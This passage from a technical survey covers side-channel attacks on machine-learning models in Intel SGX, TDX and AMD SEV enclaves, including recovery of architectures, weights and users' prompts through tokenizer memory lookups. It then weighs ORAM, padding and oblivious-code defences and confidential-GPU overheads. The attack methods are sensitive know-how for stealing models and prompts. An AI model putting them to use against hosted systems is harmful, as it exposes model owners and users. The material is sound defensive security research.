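Hornetz and colleagues found ways around these barriers. TDX lets the host block pages temporarily so that it can move a running VM to another machine. The resulting faults again reveal which pages the VM uses. The host still gets the fixed pattern when it reads private memory, but the read takes longer if the VM has recently used that cache line. The delay also shows whether the VM read or wrote the line.

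The researchers combined these signals into a record of the VM's memory accesses, accurate to a single cache line. They needed control of the host's software but no physical access and no cooperation from the VM. Their two best cache methods succeeded in all 1,000 runs of a standard test against an old implementation of the AES cipher that leaks part of its key through table lookups. All three generations of Intel server processors they tested were affected.

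One attack, aimed mainly at language models, recovered users' prompts rather than the models' weights. Before a model can process a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table to find its number. The position in the table depends on the text, so the memory accesses reveal what the user wrote. Servers usually run the tokenizer on the CPU, so moving the model to a protected GPU doesn't hide these lookups.

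The experiments used one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The adversary had to know the server program and the model's vocabulary, and spent about six hours sending prompts to find where the Llama table lay in memory. After that, one observation of each prompt was enough to recover its text, which a second language model cleaned up.

| Model | Average similarity to the original prompt | Prompts recovered perfectly |
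|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 91.5% | 287 of 500 |
| Gemma 3 | 94.2% | 316 of 500 |

Stolen prompts can still help with model extraction. An operator who recovers other customers' prompts can submit them as a customer, record the answers and train an imitation on these examples of real use. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to the model's responses, which would save the operator the cost of those queries.

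They did not try to recover an architecture, but their traces contain the kind of information that the earlier cache attacks used to do so. TDX therefore probably does not hide the architecture of a model running on a CPU from a determined operator.

### Instruction timing

Counting a program's instructions shows how much work it does, and timing them gives clues about what that work is. An observer can learn little from the duration of a single instruction, which takes only a few processor cycles, but can identify a function from the long series of durations it produces.

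Park and colleagues used this to recover architectures from SGX enclaves. Their adversary controlled the operating system, could run the model repeatedly, and knew which library and version it used. Before the attack, the adversary ran 300 networks of its own with the same library and trained a classifier to recognise the library's functions from their timings.

Each type of layer calls a characteristic sequence of functions, so the observed calls reveal the number and types of layers. The attack then counts how many times blocks of instructions repeat inside those functions. For example, one function in Darknet, an open-source library, adds a bias to each output of a layer. If its inner block runs three times, the layer has three outputs. To reduce noise in the measurements, the researchers averaged 50 runs of each victim network.

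The attack was tested on 100 randomly generated networks for each of three libraries. Each network's score is the share of its layers and settings that the attack identified correctly.

| Library | Average score | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0–100% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2–100% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5–100% |

The attack found the right number of layers in every case. It was least accurate on the settings of pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values. In Darknet, it identified the pooling window's size correctly 71% of the time.

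These averages may overstate how well the method works, because the test networks came from the same generator as the training networks. Park and colleagues therefore also attacked two established image classifiers, LeNet and VGG-7, whose layouts the generator did not produce. They recovered all of LeNet's layer types but made errors in the settings of two layers. For VGG-7, they misidentified only one activation function.

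Knowing the architecture, even without the weights, made the model easier to fool. The researchers designed adversarial images on a network with the recovered architecture and tested them on the original model. LeNet misclassified 57.8% of these images, compared with at most 34% of those designed on any of four other well-known architectures. VGG-7 misclassified 83.4%, compared with at most 46%.

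Removing branches that depend on secrets would not reliably stop this attack, because it identifies functions by long timing patterns rather than by individual branches. Intel's AEX-Notify is a more direct defence. It lets an enclave respond to interruptions, which disrupts the instruction-by-instruction measurements. Enclave developers have to opt in, and most common development frameworks did not support it when Park and colleagues wrote. AEX-Notify also does not prevent leaks through page faults, according to Spielman and colleagues.

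Timing can reveal data as well as architecture. Some processors take longer to calculate with extremely small numbers, so even a program that always executes the same instructions may run at different speeds. Spielman and colleagues cite earlier work that used this effect to recover full models in certain cases, if the adversary could time each layer precisely. They left using the effect against real libraries to future research.

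### Power readings

An adversary can sometimes measure power without a probe, because Intel processors estimate their own energy use and report it to privileged software. Different operations use different amounts of energy, so the host can look for patterns in these readings.

Park and colleagues cite two attacks of this kind. One recovered architectures on ordinary machines, and the other recovered parameters from inside SGX, but only for ReLU networks whose architecture the adversary already knew. Intel has since changed its processors' internal software to make the readings imprecise whenever SGX is enabled. This prevents much of the remote attack on SGX, but not measurements by someone who attaches equipment to the machine.

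### Ciphertext changes

Current TEEs encrypt deterministically, so an operator who can read the ciphertext can tell whether a write changed the value at an address. A running model's weights do not change, but its intermediate results do, and these depend on the weights. Yuan and colleagues exploited this leak in AMD's SEV. For each memory address, they recorded a 1 if two successive writes left the ciphertext unchanged and a 0 otherwise, which produces a long string of bits over a full run.

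The string contains too little information to calculate each weight, so the researchers looked for any set of weights that would do the same job. They trained a neural network to turn such a string into weights for a substitute model.

The training used only the adversary's own models, which performed other tasks on the same type of input. In one test, these models distinguished pairs of objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The victim model classified photographs from a different collection, ImageNet, into classes that did not appear in the training tasks. The adversary needed to know what type of input the victim accepted and whether it predicted a class or a number, but did not need its architecture, its training data or the ability to query it.

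| Task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95% | 83–89% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 90–95% | 77–88% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, one small substitute per class | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ImageNet, ten classes, majority vote of 21 substitutes | 90–95% | 91–94% |

The ten-class results are more impressive than the two-class ones, because random guessing would be right half the time with two classes. But they also required more observations, because the method treats ten classes as ten yes-or-no questions and needs at least one run of the victim for each class.

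An important gap in the evidence is that Yuan and colleagues simulated the ciphertext observations for the models that ran entirely inside a TEE, because the measuring tool they wanted to use did not work with the latest AMD firmware. They report that simulated and real observations matched on the programs they could compare. They did collect ciphertext from real hardware for a vision transformer, a larger type of image model, but they protected and attacked only its attention layers and assumed the rest was public.

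TDX closes the software route to this leak, as does the option on recent AMD processors that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor.

### From small CPU models to large GPU models

These attacks recovered different things under different assumptions, so success in one does not imply success in another.

| Study | TEE | What the adversary had to know | Target | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
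| Park and colleagues | Intel SGX | Library and its version | Small image classifiers | Most of the architecture |
| Spielman and colleagues | Intel SGX | Program and architecture | Networks with 2 or 11 inputs | First-layer weights; partial information about the second layer |
| Yuan and colleagues | AMD SEV | Type of input and task | Image classifiers with up to ten classes and a model for predicting share prices | Different weights with similar function |
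| Hornetz and colleagues | Intel TDX | Server program and vocabulary | Language models with about one billion weights | Users' prompts |

An adversary could first recover the architecture through timing and then search for the weights, but the search for exact weights scales badly. Spielman and colleagues' formula gives about 336 million runs for a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, at 20 steps per search, and the adversary would have to record the instructions of every run. A user of a language model also chooses words, not arbitrary numbers, so the adversary could not make the precise adjustments that the search requires.

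Imitating a model's function does not require its exact weights, but it is hard to do for a language model with the method Yuan and colleagues used. They split a choice among ten classes into separate yes-or-no questions, with a substitute for each. A language model chooses the next token from its whole vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in Llama 3.2, so the same method would take more than 128,000 substitutes. A better method might avoid this, but their experiments do not show one.

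*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* gives more general reasons why neural networks are harder targets than cryptographic keys. A key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a model may have billions of parameters that leak differently from layer to layer. Compilers and hardware scheduling also add noise. The survey lists threats to transformers, the networks behind current language models, among the subjects that still need research.

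Moving the model to a GPU hides most of what these four attacks observed on the CPU. With GPU confidential computing, the matrix multiplications run on a chip whose memory the host cannot read and whose instructions it cannot interrupt one by one. The CPU still handles the text and sends the GPU commands, and the host can see some of the timing and queue activity that Gu and colleagues found exposed. These signals might reveal the order and approximate size of a model's operations. A large model's architecture is therefore at greater risk than its weights, though neither Gu and colleagues nor the four studies extracted an architecture from a protected GPU.

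GPUs also have side channels. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes an attack that used leakage from switching between tenants to uncover architectural details, but this cannot happen when one confidential VM has the whole GPU to itself. Another attack recovered the weights of some layers from electromagnetic emissions, which requires the attacker to be close to the hardware.

### The vendors' position

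Processor makers do not promise to stop most of these leaks. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement published on 2 April in response to the research, describes the host's observations as "architecturally permitted". Intel says developers can prevent the attack by following its side-channel guidance when they write software that runs inside the TEE. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), published on 12 May, classifies the techniques as known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. AMD advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secrets, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

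The claim that the channels were known is fair, because Hornetz and colleagues acknowledge that an early Google review of TDX had raised several of them as theoretical concerns before the hardware was available for testing. Their contribution was to show that the attacks work. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) say on their project website that in November 2025 they notified Intel and several companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI.

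Following the advice to developers can also prevent some of the leaks. The tokenizer leaks because its table lookups depend on the text, and a different lookup method can hide these lookups. A branch-free activation function would remove the differences in instruction counts that Spielman and colleagues exploited.

But developers can follow this advice only if they know which parts of their programs leak. The survey by Spielman and colleagues suggests that they often do not, since the safety of an activation function varied with the library, the compiler settings and even the features the processor reported. Hornetz and colleagues say that developers lack practical, general tools for measuring such leaks. A model owner who uses an ordinary machine-learning library therefore cannot assume that anyone has followed the vendors' guidance.

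The recommended practices also do not prevent two kinds of leak. Code whose timing does not depend on the weights can still reveal the architecture, because a larger layer needs more work. Constant-time code does not prevent ciphertext leaks either, because the values it writes still change. Yuan and colleagues used observations from matrix multiplication, even though it follows a fixed pattern. To prevent ciphertext leaks, the owner needs hardware that hides the ciphertext or software that deliberately varies what it writes.

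Intel's AEX-Notify and its TDX countermeasure both try to stop an operator from following a program one instruction at a time. Intel improved the TDX countermeasure after researchers defeated it, and the improved version stopped every such attack then known. *TDXploit*, a later paper, describes an attack that predicts the countermeasure's behaviour by observing the attacker's own VM. The attack followed individual instructions with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was better than without the countermeasure. Google's review of TDX 1.5 acknowledges this research and describes the bypassed protections as defence in depth, meaning an additional layer rather than a guarantee.

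Some fixes are possible only in hardware. Hornetz and colleagues propose that Intel let owners disable page blocking for VMs that never move between machines. They also propose that the cache keep a VM's data separate from the host's attempts to read the same address, which would remove the timing difference. Until processors offer such options, a model owner has to assume the host operator can observe memory accesses and timing, and choose software accordingly.

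## How can data-oblivious computation hide what a model does, and at what price?

Data-oblivious software prevents a host operator from learning about a model through its memory accesses and branches. For an image classifier with a public architecture, it adds about 1% to the running time. The overhead is far larger when a program has to look up entries in a large table, use only part of a layer, or hide the architecture.

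### The formal definition

Let P be everything the adversary may know, such as the size of the input, and let s be everything secret. Let T(P, s) be the trace, meaning the memory addresses and branches that the adversary can observe while the program runs. The program is data-oblivious if, for any two secrets s and s′ that fit the same P,

T(P, s) ≈ T(P, s′)

The symbol ≈ means that no adversary with realistic computing power can tell the two traces apart noticeably better than by guessing. A program that uses no random numbers must produce identical traces. ORAM uses random numbers and produces a new trace on every run, so its traces need only look alike statistically.

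Qu and colleagues prove the security of TENNOR, their training system, with a closely related test. They show that a program given only P, and none of the secrets, can generate fake traces that look like the real ones, so the real traces reveal nothing beyond P.

If a program branches on the sign of a hidden unit's sum, its trace can depend on a secret weight. The toy network's first hidden unit, for example, computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). For the input (2, 1), the sum is 3, but it would be −5 if the first weight were −2 instead of 2, so the program would take different paths for these two models. The branch-free version runs the same instructions and uses the same addresses for both.

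### Secret inputs, weights and architectures

The definition covers only what the designer counts as secret. Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018), in *PRIVADO*, put the user's input and the weights into s and the architecture into P. Qu and colleagues likewise treat the training data and weights as secret, but not the architecture. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, aim to hide the user's data but not the architecture. An operator who watched any of these systems could learn the number and sizes of the layers, and the system would still meet its own definition.

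In *OBFUSCURO*, Ahmad, Joe and colleagues distinguish two goals that tend to be confused under the word "oblivious": hiding the input of a program that the adversary knows, and hiding the program itself from an adversary who may choose the inputs and see the outputs. Defending against model extraction requires something close to the second goal, because the thief is often a customer who wants the weights and architecture rather than another user's query. Hiding other users' inputs helps only indirectly, by denying the operator realistic queries for training an imitation.

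### Which parts of a network need changing

Most of a network needs no change, because dense matrix multiplication already has a fixed access pattern. Grover and colleagues cite an estimate that convolutions, which programs usually carry out as matrix multiplications, make up more than 90% of the computation in many modern networks. The remaining parts can leak in different ways:

| Part of the network | What may depend on a secret | Oblivious replacement |
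|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Nothing, unless the program skips zeros | Multiply by the zeros as well |
| ReLU and similar activations | Which branch runs | Conditional move, or a vector instruction for the maximum |
| Sigmoid and softmax | Early exits for extreme values | An exponential function without early exits |
| Max pooling and choosing the highest score | Which comparisons succeed | Conditional move after every comparison |
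| Embedding lookup | Which row of a table the program reads | Full scan, ORAM, or computing the row |
| Sparse layer | Which neurons the program uses | Fixed-size lists, full scans and sorting in a fixed order |
| Expert selection | Which parts of the model run, and how often | The same padded amount of work for every expert |

A conditional move is a processor instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. To compute max(0, s), the program loads 0 and s into registers, compares them, uses a conditional move to select the larger one and writes the result to a fixed address. The program makes the selection in registers because the operator cannot see them, whereas the operator could see a choice between two memory addresses.

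Max pooling replaces a small window of values with the largest one. For the window 3, 7, 2, 5, an ordinary program starts with 3, replaces it with 7, and then skips the updates for 2 and 5. An observer who sees which updates happened learns that the second value was the largest. The oblivious program performs a conditional move and a write after each of the three comparisons, whether or not the maximum has changed. The same method finds the highest-scoring token in a language model, where Umar and colleagues found that it accounted for less than 0.4% of total generation time.

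Grover and colleagues found that in 15 of the 18 activation functions in the Torch library, each branch either assigns a value or does nothing. A compiler tool can therefore find and replace these branches automatically.

It is less clear that sigmoid and softmax are safe. Grover and colleagues regard both as safe because their formulas contain no branches, and Umar and colleagues say the same of softmax. But Spielman and colleagues later found branches in the exponential functions that some libraries use to compute sigmoid and softmax. The later finding is stronger evidence, because the operator observes the compiled program and not the formula.

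### PRIVADO's overhead

PRIVADO converts the Torch library automatically and runs the result in an SGX enclave. Its authors report an average overhead of 17.18% across 11 image classifiers. The baseline is the unmodified model running outside SGX, so the figure combines the cost of the enclave with the cost of obliviousness. Grover and colleagues also timed each model in SGX without the oblivious code, which separates the two:

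| Network | Outside SGX | In SGX | In SGX with oblivious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.49 s | 0.38 s | 0.387 s |
| AlexNet | 0.99 s | 1.88 s | 1.885 s |
| DenseNet | 3.08 s | 5.60 s | 5.639 s |
| ResNet-50 | 4.51 s | 6.19 s | 6.207 s |

These times are for one image on one processor core. The total overhead ranged from −27.4% for a very small network to 90.4% for AlexNet, but nearly all of that variation came from the enclave, whose small memory slowed the larger models. Making the computation oblivious added only about 1% on average.

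To check the conversion, Grover and colleagues recorded every instruction and memory address while the converted models processed the images in their test datasets, and found no differences between the traces. This is good evidence that the user's image does not leak, but less direct evidence about extraction, because the weights stayed the same throughout. A test for extraction would compare two models with the same architecture and different weights. PRIVADO should pass such a test, since it treats weights as secret when it searches for branches. Another limit of the original test is that ordinary images may never produce the extreme values that make an exponential function exit early.

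### Path ORAM

Some operations have to select a memory location, and a conditional move alone cannot hide which one. For example, a language model normally turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by reading one row of a large table, and the row's address reveals the token.

The simplest remedy is a full scan, in which the program reads every row and keeps the required one with a conditional move. This is perfectly oblivious, but the work grows in proportion to the table's size.

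ORAM reads far fewer locations. The best-known version comes from Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Path ORAM*. It stores the data as encrypted blocks in a binary tree, in which each node has room for a few blocks and dummy blocks fill the empty spaces. A position map assigns each real block to one of the leaves at the bottom of the tree. The block may sit in any node on the path from the root to its leaf, or in a small temporary store called the stash. To fetch a block, the program takes these steps:

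1. It looks up the block's leaf in the position map.
2. It reads every node on the path from the root to that leaf and puts the real blocks into the stash.
3. It takes the wanted block from the stash and assigns it to a new random leaf.
4. It writes the old path back with fresh encryption. Each real block goes as far down the path as its own leaf allows, and dummies fill the gaps.

Ahmad and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of four leaves numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose block D belongs to leaf 11. The program reads the root, the right-hand inner node and leaf 11, then assigns D to leaf 10. The paths to 10 and 11 share the root and the right-hand inner node, so D can go back into that inner node. The next request for D reads the path to leaf 10. An observer sees two random paths and cannot tell whether both requests were for the same block.

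The cost depends on the length of a path. With N blocks, the tree has a height of L = log₂ N and therefore L + 1 levels. If each node holds Z blocks, one path contains Z(L + 1) blocks. For N = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 blocks, and Z = 4, this gives

4 × (20 + 1) = 84

Each access reads 84 blocks and writes 84, for a total of 168 transfers instead of one. A full scan would read all 1,048,576 blocks, which is about 6,200 times as many transfers. Doubling the number of blocks adds only one level to the tree, or eight transfers per access, but doubles the work of a scan.

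There is no reason to put a dense layer into ORAM. The layer needs every block anyway, so an ordinary program reads all 1,048,576 blocks in a fixed order, which reveals nothing about the weights. By the same arithmetic, fetching each block through Path ORAM would take about 176 million transfers.

### Double obliviousness

The count of 168 transfers leaves out the position map and the stash. Path ORAM assumes a trusted client that fetches data from an untrusted server and keeps both structures in private memory. Inside a TEE, both structures sit in ordinary encrypted memory, where the operator can observe the access pattern too. If the program looked up block D directly in the position map, the address of that entry would reveal D, and the tree would no longer hide which block was accessed.

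Double obliviousness means that a program hides its access pattern both in the outer storage and in the structures it uses inside the TEE. Programs usually do this by scanning the whole stash on every access. Scanning a position map with a million entries would take almost as much work as scanning the data, so larger systems store the map in a second, smaller ORAM, whose own map may go into a third.

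This requirement can change which ORAM is fastest. Circuit ORAM, another tree-based design, reads two extra paths when it puts blocks back, but it needs a much smaller stash. In Umar and colleagues' setup, its stash held 10 blocks, compared with 150 for Path ORAM. Circuit ORAM was faster there because scanning a smaller stash inside the enclave saved more time than the extra reads took. Ahmad and colleagues kept the stash in the processor's registers, the only storage in SGX that an operator cannot watch through memory side channels.

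### Embedding lookups

Umar and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They ran the whole model on a CPU in an SGX enclave with enough memory to hold it.

They also tested a method that avoids the embedding table. The program applies many hash functions to the token's number, scales the results to between −1 and 1, and feeds them into a small dense network that computes the embedding. Every token goes through the same operations, so no memory address depends on the token.

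| Embedding method | Processing a prompt of 256 tokens | Producing one more token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 184 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Computed embedding | 190 ms | 38.9 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 251 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Full scan | 535 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Path ORAM | 3,356 ms | 51.5 ms |

On long prompts, Path ORAM was six times slower than a full scan, even though it needs far fewer transfers. This is partly because it has to handle the tokens one after another and update its internal structures each time. A scan is a simple pass through memory, which processors do very quickly.

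The computed embedding added 2–5% to the total running time. It also required retraining the model and made the model slightly worse, raising its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) from 14.6 to 15.0. ORAM returns the original embeddings exactly but needed 514 megabytes for a 196-megabyte table.

These overheads are low because embedding is a small part of a language model's work, but it can be most of a recommendation model's. Umar and colleagues tested one such model with 26 embedding tables, some with millions of rows. A prediction took 1.58 milliseconds without protection, 23.9 milliseconds with Circuit ORAM and almost eight seconds with full table scans. The fastest combination, which scanned the small tables and computed embeddings for the large ones, took 11.9 milliseconds, 7.5 times as long as without protection.

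This work protects the user's tokens, which matter less for model extraction than the weights. An attacker who observes a row number learns the user's token but not the weights stored in that row.

### Sparse layers

A sparse layer saves work by computing only the neurons that matter for the current input. Which neurons it computes depends on both the input and the weights, so skipping the rest leaks information about both.

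TENNOR addresses this for training networks with very wide output layers, which may have one neuron for each of several hundred thousand labels. It groups similar neurons into buckets and uses only the buckets that best match each input. Fetching those buckets directly would reveal which ones the input needed, so TENNOR visits every bucket in order, compares each one with the list of requests, and obliviously copies the contents of those that match. If an input needs the second and fourth of four buckets, for example, the program still visits all four. TENNOR also adds dummy neurons to make every bucket the same size.

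The list of requests also needs protection. TENNOR sorts it with a sorting network, which compares and conditionally swaps fixed pairs of positions. The sequence of pairs depends only on the length of the list, so sorting 4, 1, 3, 2 leaves the same trace as sorting 1, 2, 3, 4.

Qu and colleagues ran TENNOR in a confidential VM with Intel TDX and compared it with a similar training program that used Path ORAM. With a batch of 32 training examples, they measured the following:

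| Output labels | Path ORAM, one batch | TENNOR with 44 threads, one batch | Speed-up | TENNOR, one pass through the training data (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 248 seconds | 37 times | 30.5 hours |
| 92,814 | 16 hours | 696 seconds | 83 times | 257 hours |
| 325,056 | 208 hours | 1,578 seconds | 470 times | 24,364 hours |

With only eight threads, the speed-up on the smallest dataset was about 13 times, so the full range at this batch size was 13 to 470 times. The Path ORAM baseline used a single thread, which favours TENNOR in the comparison, but it was not doubly oblivious and its training computation still leaked, which favours the baseline.

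TENNOR is much faster than generic ORAM but still impractical for its largest test case. The widely quoted reduction from 208 hours to 26 minutes applies to a single batch of 32 examples. One pass through the largest dataset would still take almost three years, and training usually needs several passes. The experiments also concern training, where the program must write updated weights back obliviously, a step that running a finished model would avoid.

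### Expert selection

Many large language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. *MoEcho* (2025) describes an attack that identifies the chosen experts from the memory pages the model recently used. Its example model uses 6 of 64 experts at a time.

The most direct oblivious replacement runs all the experts and discards the unwanted results. For one token in that model, this would multiply the expert computation by 64/6, or almost 11, and cancel the main benefit of the design. When a server processes many tokens together, it can instead add dummy tokens until every expert receives the same number. This padding can require less computation because the real tokens are already spread across the experts.

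*CipherGenome* (2026) measured leakage from a model of genetic sequences. The server computes on encrypted numbers but still learns how many tokens each expert receives. Using only those counts, a simple classifier picked the correct one of 16 groups of organisms for 54.9% of sequences, compared with 6.25% by chance. Partial padding, which revealed only one number per layer, reduced this to 8.9% but required 1.38 times as many token slots as no padding. Full padding removed the leak but required 2.71 times as many.

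Those ratios may not carry over to a TEE, where computation is much faster relative to data movement, or to a model with a different number of experts. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends similar padding for language models but leaves the study of its overhead to future work.

### Padding the architecture

Memory traffic can reveal a layer's dimensions even if every branch is oblivious. Suppose a convolutional layer takes a single 28 × 28 image, and an observer counts 150 weights read and 3,456 outputs written. A filter of width f with d output channels has f² × d weights, and an output of width w has w² × d values. The only square numbers that divide 150 are 1 and 25, so f is either 1 or 5. It can't be 1, because d would then be 150, which doesn't divide 3,456. So the filter is 5 wide, and the layer has 6 output channels, each 24 wide.

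Padding can hide these numbers completely. The owner publishes a maximum size and makes every model do the amount of work that the maximum requires. Suppose the secret model has six dense layers of 512 neurons and the public limit is eight layers of 1,024. The owner fills the unused parts of each layer with zero weights and adds two layers that pass their input on unchanged. The program must carry out all the extra multiplications, including those by zero. Counting only the weights between equally wide layers, the work grows from

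6 × 512² = 1,572,864

to

8 × 1,024² = 8,388,608

multiplications, an increase of 5.3 times. The observer learns only that the model fits within the limit. A tighter limit costs less but reveals more. PRIVADO, TENNOR and the embedding methods of Umar and colleagues all leave out this kind of padding, so their low or improved costs do not include a secret architecture.

Hardware researchers have looked for lower-overhead ways to confuse an observer. In *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava try to hide the boundary between one layer and the next. An observer can usually recognise this boundary because the processor starts to read values it has just written. Their design, a kind of ORAM substitute for neural networks, shuffles a limited set of addresses around each boundary and adds dummy accesses there. It also scatters the whole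 model across memory in random order.

In simulations of four small image classifiers, the full defence increased memory accesses by an average of 4.48% when it shuffled up to 64 addresses at each boundary, and by 39.34% when it shuffled up to 512. The attack narrowed each architecture down to between one and eight candidates without the defence, which increased the number of candidates by many orders of magnitude.

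This is weaker protection than the formal definition requires. An observer can recognise the shuffles and, because there is one at each layer boundary, can count the layers. Che and Wang also object in *DNNCloak* that shuffling addresses does not hide the pattern of writing values and then reading them. Shuffling also does little to hide the size of a large layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 16.8 million weights, so uncertainty about several hundred accesses at each end conceals less than 0.01% of its size. Liu and colleagues present the falling overhead in larger networks as an advantage, but with a fixed number of shuffled addresses, the protection also falls.

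Che and Wang split layers into a random number of smaller ones, keep a random share of the intermediate results on the chip, and add dummy accesses so that pooling layers appear to access memory as often as convolutional ones. Keeping results on the chip reduces memory traffic, and they report that memory time could fall to 86% of the unprotected level. But the design requires changes to the chip, so a model owner who rents existing hardware cannot use it. It is also meant to mislead known attacks rather than to make all architectures indistinguishable.

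OBFUSCURO comes closest to hiding an entire program on existing processors. It divides the program into small blocks of equal size, fetches instructions and data through ORAM, and always runs the current block at the same address. Small test programs took on average 51 times as long under OBFUSCURO as under ordinary SGX.

### Running time and ciphertext changes

Running time can still vary when the access pattern is oblivious. A larger model takes longer unless the owner pads it, and a language model takes longer to process a long prompt or write a long answer. Grover and colleagues and Qu and colleagues exclude timing attacks from their guarantees, and Umar and colleagues treat the slow arithmetic on extremely small numbers as a separate problem. OBFUSCURO keeps every program running until a preset time has passed, so every run takes as long as the longest one permitted.

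Ciphertext changes can reveal the comparison results that a conditional move is meant to hide. For the pooling window 3, 7, 2, 5, the oblivious program writes the current maximum to the same address after each comparison. The first write replaces 3 with 7, and the next two replace 7 with 7. With deterministic encryption, the ciphertext changes at the first write and stays the same at the next two. An operator who can read the ciphertext after each write therefore learns which comparisons found a larger value, as if the program had used branches.

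The compiler is another weak point because it can put branches back into the code. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues wrote their basic oblivious operations directly in processor instructions and turned off the compiler's optimisations. Even so, they claim obliviousness only for the algorithm, not the complete compiled program.

### Large language models on GPUs

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a large language model that runs obliviously from end to end on a GPU. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a system that combines an Intel TDX confidential VM and an NVIDIA H100. It makes the tokenizer and the step that turns the model's output back into text oblivious, and both run on the CPU. The model runs unchanged on the GPU, and Lee and colleagues assume that nobody can observe accesses to the GPU's own memory.

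The prompt-stealing attack by Hornetz and colleagues made protecting the tokenizer urgent, but they had found that a straightforward ORAM defence made it 53 to 369 times slower. Lee and colleagues tuned Circuit ORAM and reduced the slowdown to 19.3 times, though users still waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of an answer. The tokenizer ran more than 600 times slower on the GPU, because it makes long chains of small decisions that a GPU cannot process in parallel.

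OTRO uses an older method called square-root ORAM. The program stores the N entries of a table in a secret random order, along with some dummies. The first time it needs an entry, it reads that entry's position and keeps a copy in a stash. If it needs the same entry again, it takes the copy and reads an unused dummy instead. It never reads the same position twice, so the observer sees only a series of random positions. The dummies eventually run out (after √N accesses in the standard version), and the program has to shuffle everything again. For a table of 128,256 entries, the size of Llama 3.2's vocabulary, that would happen after about 358 lookups.

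A tokenizer's tables never change, so OTRO can keep several copies in different random orders. It uses one copy for lookups while it reshuffles another. It also splits long prompts into pieces, so the GPU can work on one piece while the CPU prepares the next. In tests on models with 4 to 12 billion weights, OTRO's wait for the first token matched that of the unprotected system on Llama, Qwen and the larger Gemma model, at prompt lengths typical of real services. The prompt's length remains visible.

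OTRO therefore removes a demonstrated leak and adds almost no waiting time, but it protects users' text, not the model's weights or architecture. On the GPU, the dense layers already use every weight in a fixed order, and confidential computing hides the GPU's memory accesses from the host's software. Expert selection, the timing of GPU operations and the sizes of the layers still need to be hidden, and no measurements show how much overhead hiding all three would add in a large model.

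## How much speed does a trusted execution environment cost?

A GPU in confidential mode does arithmetic almost as fast as an unprotected one. The delays arise when the processor and the GPU exchange data or commands, and when several GPUs exchange partial results. On a current GPU, a well-configured language model service loses about 1 to 3% of its throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second across all users. Software not adapted to confidential mode can lose 30 to 40% on the same hardware. These figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a study of the B200 that Khan, Asad and Grunseid published in August 2026. Their employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing, as do the employers of several others who have measured its speed. The figures cover isolation only and exclude the overhead of data-oblivious code.

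### Arithmetic inside the GPU

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a B300 for Phala, another confidential-computing company. In confidential mode, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that needed no contact with the processor until the end took 7,038 milliseconds in confidential mode and 7,029 unprotected, a difference of about 0.1%.

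This fits the evidence that the B300's own memory is unencrypted, so the GPU has nothing to decrypt while it computes. The result of a test of memory access alone fits less well, because speed fell by about 9%, from 3,156 to 2,879 gigabytes per second.

### Copying data to the GPU

Copies to the GPU slow down because the processor uses software to encrypt everything it puts into the staging buffer. Yin and Wang measured a fall from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. Khan and colleagues measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the B200 and traced the limit to the processor. Each GPU's encrypted session runs on a single processor core, which can encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second, and adding threads did not help. Yin and Wang reached up to 34 gigabytes per second by copying from several processes at once.

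Confidential mode also makes copying from locked ("pinned") memory slower than copying from ordinary memory. Programmers usually pin the memory they copy from so that the GPU can fetch the data directly, which is normally faster. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode reduced copy speeds from 55.7 to between 4 and 11 gigabytes per second for pinned memory, but only from 19.2 to 15.0 for ordinary memory.

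Bandwidth matters mainly when a model loads, because only a few kilobytes cross the link for each token once it is in service. The weights of GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, occupy 59 gibibytes. At Yin and Wang's transfer rates, they would take 1.1 seconds to cross the link unprotected and 5.6 seconds in confidential mode. The actual load took 287 seconds with the standard loading program and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang designed for confidential mode. They call this a 34-fold slowdown, but both loads ran in confidential mode, so the ratio doesn't show how much protection slows loading.

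### Launching work on the GPU

Each kernel, a function that runs on the GPU, needs a launch command from the CPU, and generating a single token can require hundreds of these commands. On an ordinary machine, the CPU writes the commands to a queue in its own memory, and the GPU reads them. In confidential mode, the GPU cannot access that queue. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's solution for the address space that the CPU and GPU share, in which the driver places certain command queues in protected GPU memory. The VM cannot write there directly, so special launch channels start the work indirectly.

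Khan and colleagues measured how long a launch takes, using a small test program that contained no serving software. An unprotected launch took 3.45 microseconds and a confidential one took 15.7, an increase of about 12 microseconds. Waiting for the GPU to finish took the same time in both modes.

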